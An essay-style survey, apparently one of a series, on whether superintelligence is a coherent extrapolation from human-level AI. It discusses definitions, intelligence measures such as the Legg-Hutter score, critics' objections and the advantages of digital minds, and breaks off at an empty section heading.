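# Whether Superintelligence Is a Coherent Extrapolation from Human-Level Intelligence

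## What superintelligence means and what the extrapolation claims

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intelligence far above that of the most capable people. Most writers today use the word for machines, though some have also considered people with biologically enhanced brains. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists. People who expect one extrapolate from human-level intelligence. They argue that engineers will build a machine that thinks about as well as a person, and that the same methods, or better ones, will then produce machines beyond that level. Critics doubt that the second step follows from the first, and some doubt that "beyond that level" has a definite meaning.

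### Definitions

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must far surpass the best person at every intellectual activity, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays.

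Good argued that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He inferred that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. One can accept his definition of an ultraintelligent machine but reject this inference, because such a machine might be possible and yet improve itself slowly or not at all.

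Good did not specify in what way the machine would be better. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises three ways that Bostrom's book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that split into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, but it need not be faster or better at the work they already do. Bostrom's analogy is the difference between humans and other animals.

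In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. It is unclear what ten times the quality would mean, because a mind can improve in several ways. Bostrom says that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but share the same "indirect reach", since any of them could eventually build the others. If so, it matters less which form comes first. But a fast mind can build a better one only if it can do the design work given enough time, and a sceptic about the quality form need not accept that it can.

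*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a more recent and much stricter definition. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. The paper uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system roughly as intelligent as one person, meaning that it reaches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current systems already beat people at many things while failing at others.

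Under this definition, an ASI should reliably outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should finish perhaps ten times sooner. At the low end, that is 100,000 expert-years of work in about one year. The 2010 cut-off keeps "human level" from rising as better tools make people more capable. Without a cut-off, a large enough group could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test with no comparison group, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large number of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They rejected this test, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

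Many levels of ability lie between a median person and an entire research field. A machine with expert-level skill in every subject would already have broader expertise than any living person, and Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence. They define the thresholds only roughly because they treat intelligence as a continuum, as in the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's reward over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight.

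### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Massimo Pigliucci, reporting on a talk for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers refused to define any of these terms. The published paper does define them, if loosely.) The argument then runs:

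1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers defines the term this narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence. He also defines intelligence here by a system's behaviour, meaning the outputs it produces. This sets aside the dispute over whether a machine could be conscious or really understand anything.

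He offers two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it too. An opponent can reply that the brain is not a purely mechanical system, or that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that AI can reach the human level.

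Premise 2 is the extrapolation itself, and it depends on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. By definition, if an extendible method produces the first human-level AI, engineers can extend it to produce AI+. The premise still needs an argument that the method will be extendible, because some methods are not. Biological reproduction, for example, produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

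Copying a brain fails the test as well. Suppose that engineers scan someone's brain and simulate it neuron by neuron. Making the simulation more accurate would make it behave more like the original person, but even a perfect simulation would only match that person. To get AI+ from emulated brains, someone would have to do something more, such as modifying them or setting large clusters of them to work on finding another method. Chalmers thinks emulation would probably help in this way. Speed alone would not be enough, because he does not count a system as more intelligent just for being faster. Bostrom would call a faithful copy that ran a thousand times faster than its original a speed superintelligence, but Chalmers would call it ordinary AI.

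Chalmers finds direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning more promising. Nearly every program can be improved, and engineers can refine a learning algorithm or train it for longer. He says an opponent could argue that humans are already at a limit of possible intelligence, that they are at a local peak with no easy path upwards, or that our ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly our own level. He finds none of these very plausible. It would be a strange coincidence if a general limit fell just where humans are, but a limit near the human level need not be a coincidence if the method itself refers to humans. Like the copied brain, a system that learns by imitating human work has a human target, so it might resemble that brain more than Chalmers's treatment of machine learning allows.

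Premise 3 is Good's explosion. It assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But returns might diminish. In an example Chalmers gives, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began, however many generations follow. Chalmers names diminishing returns among the most promising grounds for resisting the argument. They count against only this route, though, since people might also build a very capable machine without an explosion.

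All of this assumes that intelligence is a single measurable thing, but Chalmers thinks the argument can do without that assumption. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that systems with more of it can build systems with even more, and a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as the ability to do science. Someone making this argument has to show the link separately for each ability, though, and a link that holds among humans might not hold among machines.

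### Two starting positions

Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes "no human ceiling", meaning that AI capabilities will not stop advancing when they match those of the most capable humans. Its authors see no "fundamental blockers" at the human level and support this view with three claims. First, machines already outperform every human at some well-defined tasks, such as chess and protein-structure prediction. Second, AI systems are becoming more general, so the number of such tasks should grow. Third, the authors looked for a principled argument that progress must stop at the human level and found none, though they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

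The assumption is only that the best human at a given task does not mark the upper limit, which is a weaker claim than the DeepMind definition of ASI makes. A machine could beat the best human at every task by a small margin and still fall far short of tens of thousands of experts. Genewein and colleagues go somewhat further and think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. But they add that diminishing returns or hard limits may determine how intelligent AI gets, and that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

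By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard superintelligent AI as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they explain that the word "intelligence" conflates capability and power. The world they describe has highly capable AI but not superintelligent AI. People and organisations mostly remain in control of it, and controlling it makes up a growing share of people's work.

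### Meaning, possibility and timing

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the opposing camp, attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". These are different claims, since arguing that superintelligence is impossible assumes that the word means something. A perpetual-motion machine is a clear idea that physics rules out, whereas a place north of the North Pole can be dismissed without physics because the idea itself is not clear.

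When such a system might arrive is a separate question. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Good's date has passed, which counts against his forecast but not his definition. The 2025 DeepMind paper also separates the two questions, with one assumption about the human ceiling and another that timelines are uncertain. Whether superintelligence is a coherent extrapolation from human-level intelligence depends on meaning and possibility, so a person could accept that it is and still expect it to take centuries.

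### What the extrapolation needs

Anyone who extrapolates from a human-level machine to a system that outperforms whole organisations of experts has to justify the following assumptions.

1. "More intelligent than a human" picks out something definite, so that one can compare systems above the human level as well as below it.
2. A human-level system gains something by running on a computer. If it gained nothing, it would be one more human mind.
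3. The gain amounts to more than ordinary human thinking with extra speed and memory, or else speed and memory are enough by themselves.
4. Physics allows computers to do far more than brains do.
5. Enough of the problems that people care about yield to extra computing power. For some problems, the time that every known method needs grows so quickly with the size of the problem that a machine a million times faster gets only slightly further.
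6. The available data contain enough to learn from. However clever a reasoner is, it cannot recover information that its evidence leaves out.
7. Systems that learn from human work can go beyond the people who produced it.
8. The tasks that matter have headroom, meaning that the best human performance falls well short of the best possible. Noughts and crosses has none, since any careful adult already plays it perfectly.

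## Whether intelligence can be measured beyond the human level

Some critics deny that "more intelligent than a human" picks out something definite. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask whether machines will pass the human level.

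### Kelly's objections and "strange intelligence"

Kelly argues against picturing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, a human genius higher up and future machines above that. He points out that nobody has a measurement that ranks animals as different as octopuses, parrots, gorillas and horses from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though people can do many things squirrels cannot. Kelly thinks every kind of mind has its own combination of abilities, and he expects machines to have new combinations that are different from ours but not above them.

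He has four other objections. Human minds are not general-purpose, and machine minds will not be either. Reproducing human thought in another material will cost too much. No dimension of intelligence is infinite, and we may already be at or near the limit. Thinking is only one factor in progress, since nobody can find out how cells age without experiments. These four objections concern what machines could become or achieve, and only his earlier claim about dimensions questions whether the comparison is meaningful.

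Kelly does not hold to that claim consistently. He predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction can only be true or false if it makes sense to say that one entity does everything better. He supports it with a comparison to physical strength. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class beat people at speed, lifting and precision cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This comparison is a reason to think superintelligence is unlikely, but not that the concept is meaningless. That reason is weaker if a group of machines can count as one system, as Genewein and colleagues allow when they say an ASI could consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

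Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Suppose someone assigns a weight to every type of cognitive task, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into one number. The system might score 3.56 on this "Model X", but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible a measure of general intelligence and gives a very different result. They think choosing weights that suit humans does not help much, because it favours tasks our species happens to be good at, like learning languages, over ones we cannot do, like detecting electrical fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

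Chilson and Schwitzgebel call machine intelligence "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses form an unfamiliar pattern. A system may be superhuman in one domain and worse than a child in another, or make a bizarre mistake in the middle of brilliant work. Image classifiers, for example, identify objects under a huge range of conditions, yet researchers can fool them with changes to a picture that no person would notice. The two philosophers compare these failures to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A language model's high score on an IQ test is also weak evidence of broad ability, because even if such scores go with other abilities in people, they may not in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines have a different architecture from ours.

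People who expect superintelligence can accept most of this. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no, and adds that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans far outdo chimpanzees. This comparison does not need a scale, and it would still hold if chimpanzees turned out to be better at a few odd tasks. But it is easy because the gap is so wide. Judging closer cases requires knowing how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

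### The Legg-Hutter score

The Legg-Hutter score is an attempt to choose the weights without reference to humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. Chess fits this scheme, and so does a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The score of an agent is

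Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) ("upsilon of pi") is its score. The letter μ stands for one environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment, meaning every environment a computer program could simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long string of random digits almost always has high complexity because no short program can produce it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) turns this length into a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one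 in a million.

The weights have to be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. Someone who doubts the razor has no reason to prefer these weights to others.

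The score strongly favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A trivial program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation would score higher. People are harder to place. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

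AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, and it considers simpler ones more probable in the same proportions as the score's weights. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. Its score is the maximum because the score is an average of expected reward under those weights, and AIXI maximises that average.

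This does not make AIXI the best agent in every environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes wins each of the first twelve notes. Any intelligent player will then say yes to the thirteenth, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. An intelligent agent does what is most likely to succeed given what it knows, so a less intelligent agent can sometimes do better by luck.

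No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. For example, an agent could store a long enough list of the first moves AIXI would make. The proof shows that such a list exists, but not how to produce it. So the score gives "more intelligent than a human" a definite meaning and puts a ceiling on intelligence, but it does not show how far below that ceiling humans are.

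Nobody can compute an exact universal intelligence score for any real agent, so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. More recently, *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues) introduced a test for claims of AGI and superintelligence that measures how well a system compresses and predicts data, without relying on human questions and expected answers.

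### Rankings that depend on the weights and rankings that do not

A toy example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three tasks, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and three agents get the following results.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score | Score with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.3375 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.7125 |
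| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.806 | 0.806 |

Agent A scores higher than agent B because it is good at the most heavily weighted task. If the weights were reversed, B would score much higher than A. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that, for this pair, neither agent is more intelligent until someone chooses the weights, and another reasonable person could choose different ones.

But C does better than both on every task, so it ranks first under any weighting of the tasks, provided that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The usual definitions of superintelligence are about performance on tasks rather than a score, so a machine that beats people at everything is more capable than people, however many dimensions intelligence has.

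However, the definitions say "virtually all" tasks, and if exceptions are allowed, the result can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose that a machine scores 0.4 higher than the best human on 99 tasks and 0.4 lower on the hundredth. The human scores higher overall only if that one task carries more than half of the total weight. A critic could choose such weights but would struggle to defend them. If the machine leads by only 0.05 on the 99 tasks and trails by 0.5 on the last, putting a tenth of the total weight on that task is enough to reverse the result. The objection that intelligence has many dimensions is therefore strong against a machine slightly above the human level but weak against one far above it.

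If C outperforms A on every task, then C is better than A, but no fact makes it 10% better or twice as good. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering. Exponential growth also requires units. Chalmers's fallback, a self-amplifying capacity such as programming ability, would at least give forecasters something more specific to measure.

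### The choice of tasks and of reference machine

The example of agent C works only because the list of tasks is limited. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, there is a first moment at which they choose different actions. One can build an environment that gives full reward forever if an agent makes the second agent's choice at that moment, and nothing if it makes the first agent's. The second agent does better there, however badly it does elsewhere. Even an agent that does nothing is the best in some environments.

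So "better at everything" has to mean better at everything on some list. Genewein and colleagues say that one could limit the Legg-Hutter score to tasks of current and future human interest, though a strict limit would lose many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees. Those guarantees matter little to anyone who just wants to know whether a machine could outdo people at medicine, engineering and persuasion. The limit does make the standard human-centred, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain. But people who ask about superintelligence usually want to know what it would do to the human world, and a human-centred list is right for that purpose.

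Leike and Hutter's other result concerns the weights. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a string, because any such machine can run another's programs after loading an interpreter. Changing machines therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter, whatever the string. The number of mistakes that an ideal predictor makes also changes by no more than a constant. Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could still change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

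Leike and Hutter construct a worst case. For any computable pattern of behaviour, such as doing nothing, they show how to build a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one peculiar world. This world looks normal as long as the agent does nothing, but if the agent ever does anything else, its reward is zero for ever. An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. It never discovers that the punishment is imaginary, because it would have to act to find out. This AIXI can score close to the minimum if an ordinary machine sets the weights for the intelligence score, but if the rigged machine sets them, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

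Requiring the reference machine to run ordinary programs with only a short interpreter does not exclude such rigged machines. For a machine that makes AIXI obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the interpreter needs only about 10 bits. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short interpreters in both directions only moves the problem to the choice of starting machine, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), does not solve this problem either.

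Leike and Hutter designed these worst cases to break the measure. The cases rule out a proof that the choice of programming language never matters, so mathematics alone will not supply neutral weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The cases do not show that two ordinary programming languages would disagree about whether a person is more intelligent than a mouse.

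### No free lunch

A different mathematical objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, under which any advantage an algorithm has on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another. Suppose, for example, that a program sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, so even a very intelligent program could do no better than chance. "Repeat the last digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four.

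The theorem assumes that all sequences are equally likely. If the last two digits instead match in 80% of cases, the rule "repeat the last digit" is right 80% of the time and the opposite rule only 20%. The real world has regularities of this kind, and a learner that exploits them beats one that does not. Legg and Hutter make the same point to critics who use the theorem against their score. The theorem does not apply to the score, they argue, because the score does not weight all environments equally. They accept that a similar theorem might limit computable agents, but they knew of none.

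In a 2017 essay, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued from the no free lunch theorem that superintelligence can be defined but cannot exist. He concedes that the theorem covers all possible problems, however unlikely, so he relies on what he calls a no free lunch principle. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other species in every environment, which would have to resist heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Adapting to one environment usually makes an organism worse suited to others, and Hoel thinks minds face the same trade-off. In his view, no single brain or network will play perfect Go, factor immense numbers, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and plan world domination. Even if a generalist did reasonably well at everything, he argues, specialists would outcompete it.

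One of Hoel's readers replied that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the no free lunch theorems. There may be a boundary at which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but humans could be far inside it, and a mind inside it can improve all its abilities at once. The reader also noted that software can reshape itself for the task at hand, and that a limit can exist without being near us. For example, machines can be very fast by human standards even though nothing travels faster than light.

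This reply seems right, and it also answers Kelly's objections that engineers can never optimise every dimension and that a general-purpose machine cannot outperform specialised ones. A superintelligence only has to outperform people, who are generalists themselves. It does not have to be perfect or beat the best specialised program at each task. A general system could also use a chess program for chess and a calculator for arithmetic. Some of Hoel's evidence is also dated. He cited a study in which none of the simple AI controllers did well across a range of computer games. In a later note he accepts that individual systems can now do very well at many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent "general" AI within his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

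### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed about the same question. LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but held that the brain is extremely general because an architecture like it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

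The two claims are compatible. Writing out an arbitrary rule that turns sixty yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer takes 2^60 bits (about a billion billion), which is more than the connections in a brain could plausibly store. People can therefore learn only a tiny fraction of such rules, as LeCun's view implies. But nearly all the others are patternless tables that nobody would want to learn. People can learn a very wide range of the rules that have enough structure to be useful, which is what Hassabis means by general.

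Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They ask whether humans are truly general and argue that AGI is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. As the title suggests, they still envisage superhuman systems. Their position is a reason not to use humans as the standard of generality, but it does not imply that intelligence stops at the human level. If human abilities are a specialised set that evolution happened to favour, there is less reason to think they are close to the best possible.

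### Chollet's efficiency ratio

The AI researcher François Chollet has reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different definition. In 2019 he proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, but one needs a hundred games of practice and the other needs a million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. The faster learner also gets a higher Legg-Hutter score, because it starts collecting rewards earlier. But a gigantic table of ready-made answers could get a high Legg-Hutter score too, and Chollet would not count it as intelligent, because it doesn't need to learn anything.

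In March 2026 posts about superintelligence, quoted in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet wrote that people wrongly think of intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote, and he compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly spherical, further polishing changes little. In a longer extract that Asia Times reprinted, he says that individual smart humans are not quite at the bound.

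Chollet's claim that there is a bound is well supported. The theory behind AIXI describes a predictor that makes the fewest possible mistakes for the data it has seen, averaged over all computable environments, so no learner can be more efficient on average. The claim that people are already near the bound is much harder to establish. Genewein and colleagues place even an ASI below AIXI in data efficiency, but the gap between people and the optimum could still be wide or narrow. The ideal predictor cannot be computed, so it can't be used to measure the gap.

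How close people are to the bound may also depend on the tasks. People learn quickly to recognise faces or understand speech, but a fair comparison has to subtract the head start that evolution gave them. They learn very slowly on tasks for which evolution did not prepare them, such as Hoel's example of spotting two pixels of the same colour on a television screen.

Even a small remaining gap could matter in practice. Suppose a project takes a hundred steps and one mistake ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 13% of such projects. At 99%, they will finish about 37%, almost three times as many. This example concerns reliability, but a small gain in learning efficiency could have a similar effect if a researcher has to master many new things in succession.

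Chollet does not conclude that machines will stop at our level. He expects them to have many advantages besides intelligence, mostly because they lack biological bottlenecks such as slow processing. On his definition, a machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still do far more than any person because it runs on a computer. Whether people could get the same advantages from tools is a separate question.

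## What a human-level system gains from running on computers

The main reason to build a human-level system, when more than eight billion human minds already exist, is that people can do things with a program that nobody can do with a brain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that an operator could have about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new machines. Increasing the number of human researchers in a field that much would take years, because universities would have to train them.

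A person with a search engine and a spreadsheet can do much that an unaided person cannot, but still has to read the results and type the next instruction at human speed. Genewein and colleagues expect AI systems to benefit far more from computers than people do, and list six advantages of digital intelligence that they think will grow with computing power.

### The six advantages

The contrast is easiest to measure for input and output speed. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people process the information that affects the outcome at about 10 bits per second in all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that a typist's choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, while variations in the keystroke that leave the text the same do not count. English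 carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can usually guess the next letter, so a typist writing 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, produces about 10 bits a second. A direct connection to the brain might not help much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an implant with a huge number of channels may end up about as fast as making a phone call.

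Current language models can take in several books in seconds. By the same rule, a book of 100,000 words contains about 600,000 bits, which would take a person almost 17 hours at 10 bits per second. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because Zheng and Meister count only information that people act on, and a model may take in a book and use it poorly. A narrow channel may even have advantages. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people have to form deep models of the world and of one another because they can communicate so little, and that a machine with a wide channel might never learn to do so. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human concepts, but are unsure whether this is enough.

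A program can run faster if each step takes less time or the computer does more steps in parallel, whereas a person can't choose to think ten times faster. Many current models already use extra computing power to reason at length before they answer. This improves their answers, but Genewein and colleagues note that the improvement levels off fairly quickly, so each further gain takes more computing power.

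People can hold only a few items in mind at once and forget most of what they read. A language model can keep a long document in its working memory and has memorised large parts of the internet. In the standard design, though, the model compares every word in working memory with every other, so a document ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers do not yet have a reliable way to make a model keep learning from its work beyond what fits in working memory.

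A human mind cannot leave its brain, but engineers can move a program to a newer or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running, and can pause it for as long as they like. They already make a simpler version of such a move whenever they install a finished model on new servers. The new computer has to be powerful enough, and engineers may have to adapt the software to unfamiliar chips.

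Exact copying is probably the biggest difference. An operator can duplicate an AI system along with its memory of everything it has experienced, whereas a hospital cannot duplicate its best surgeon. The operator can also keep backups and start or stop copies as demand changes. Companies already run many copies of the same model to serve customers. Making a copy costs little, but each running copy needs its own computing power and electricity, so the budget limits how many can run.

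The last advantage is that copies of a program can share what they learn more directly than people, who each have to learn from books, teachers or practice. When developers train large models today, each copy works through different examples and calculates how its internal numbers should change, and the system then applies the average of these changes to every copy. This requires the copies to be nearly identical and the computers to exchange a great deal of data. Most models also stop learning this way when training ends, so copies at work today mostly share what they find by writing notes. Even a complete record of another agent's experience may not be enough to learn from, because it does not always show which actions caused the result.

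### How many copies there could be

Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of a human-level system and that this number grows tenfold every year. After five years it can run 100 million copies. The growth rate comes from Genewein and colleagues, whose own illustration covers ten years. Over that period, a company that starts with one copy would reach ten billion, more than the number of people alive.

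They get the rate by multiplying three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. The spending trend is the hardest to sustain, because world spending on this hardware would have to grow almost a hundredfold over five years.

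The example also assumes that the company keeps running the same system and uses all of its extra computing power for more copies. Genewein and colleagues warn that both assumptions may be wrong, since more advanced systems might each need much more computing power, and developers might use a large share of their computing power for research or simulations. They also stress that the estimate for each trend is uncertain.

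The number of copies depends heavily on the annual growth rate. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed workload to keep falling at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, 1,000 copies would become about a million in five years. They also cite an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn 1,000 copies into almost ten billion over the same period.

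Even a million copies working at human speed would do a million years of work every year, nominally ten times the 100,000 expert-years that the low end of the DeepMind definition of ASI requires in about one year. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, amount to superintelligence. But AGI as they define it only has to reach the human median on most tasks, so a year of its work may not equal an expert-year. Years of work also add up only if the work can be divided, and Genewein and colleagues ask whether groups of agents could do most research and development or only a fairly narrow set of tasks.

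### Work that has to wait

Some parts of a project take as long as they take. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave a rule for this in the 1960s, when he was studying how much faster a program runs on several processors. If a fraction s of a job cannot go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which 5 weeks are spent waiting for physical experiments. If the other 95 weeks of work go 1,000 times faster, they take about 16 hours. The project still takes a little over 5 weeks, so it is only about 20 times faster overall. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 16 hours. If half of the project were spent waiting, speeding up the rest could make it at most twice as fast.

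How much waiting matters depends on the standard for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to finish perhaps ten times sooner than the human experts. A system that thinks 1,000 times faster can do that if the experts spend no more than slightly under a tenth of their time waiting. Mathematics research should easily meet this condition, but a study that has to follow patients for years will not.

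But the waiting time may not be fixed. More capable researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose them better, and a larger group can run several at once if it has the equipment. Simulations can also replace some experiments. However, Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take a certain time, and that nobody can simulate a new organism accurately enough over long periods. Experiments on software take time too, since improving AI requires training and testing large models.

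Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding copies of a system as well as the gain from making each copy faster. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand copies cannot work on the steps at the same time. They can each try a different proof, which helps if the hard part is finding the right approach.

### Coordination and shared mistakes

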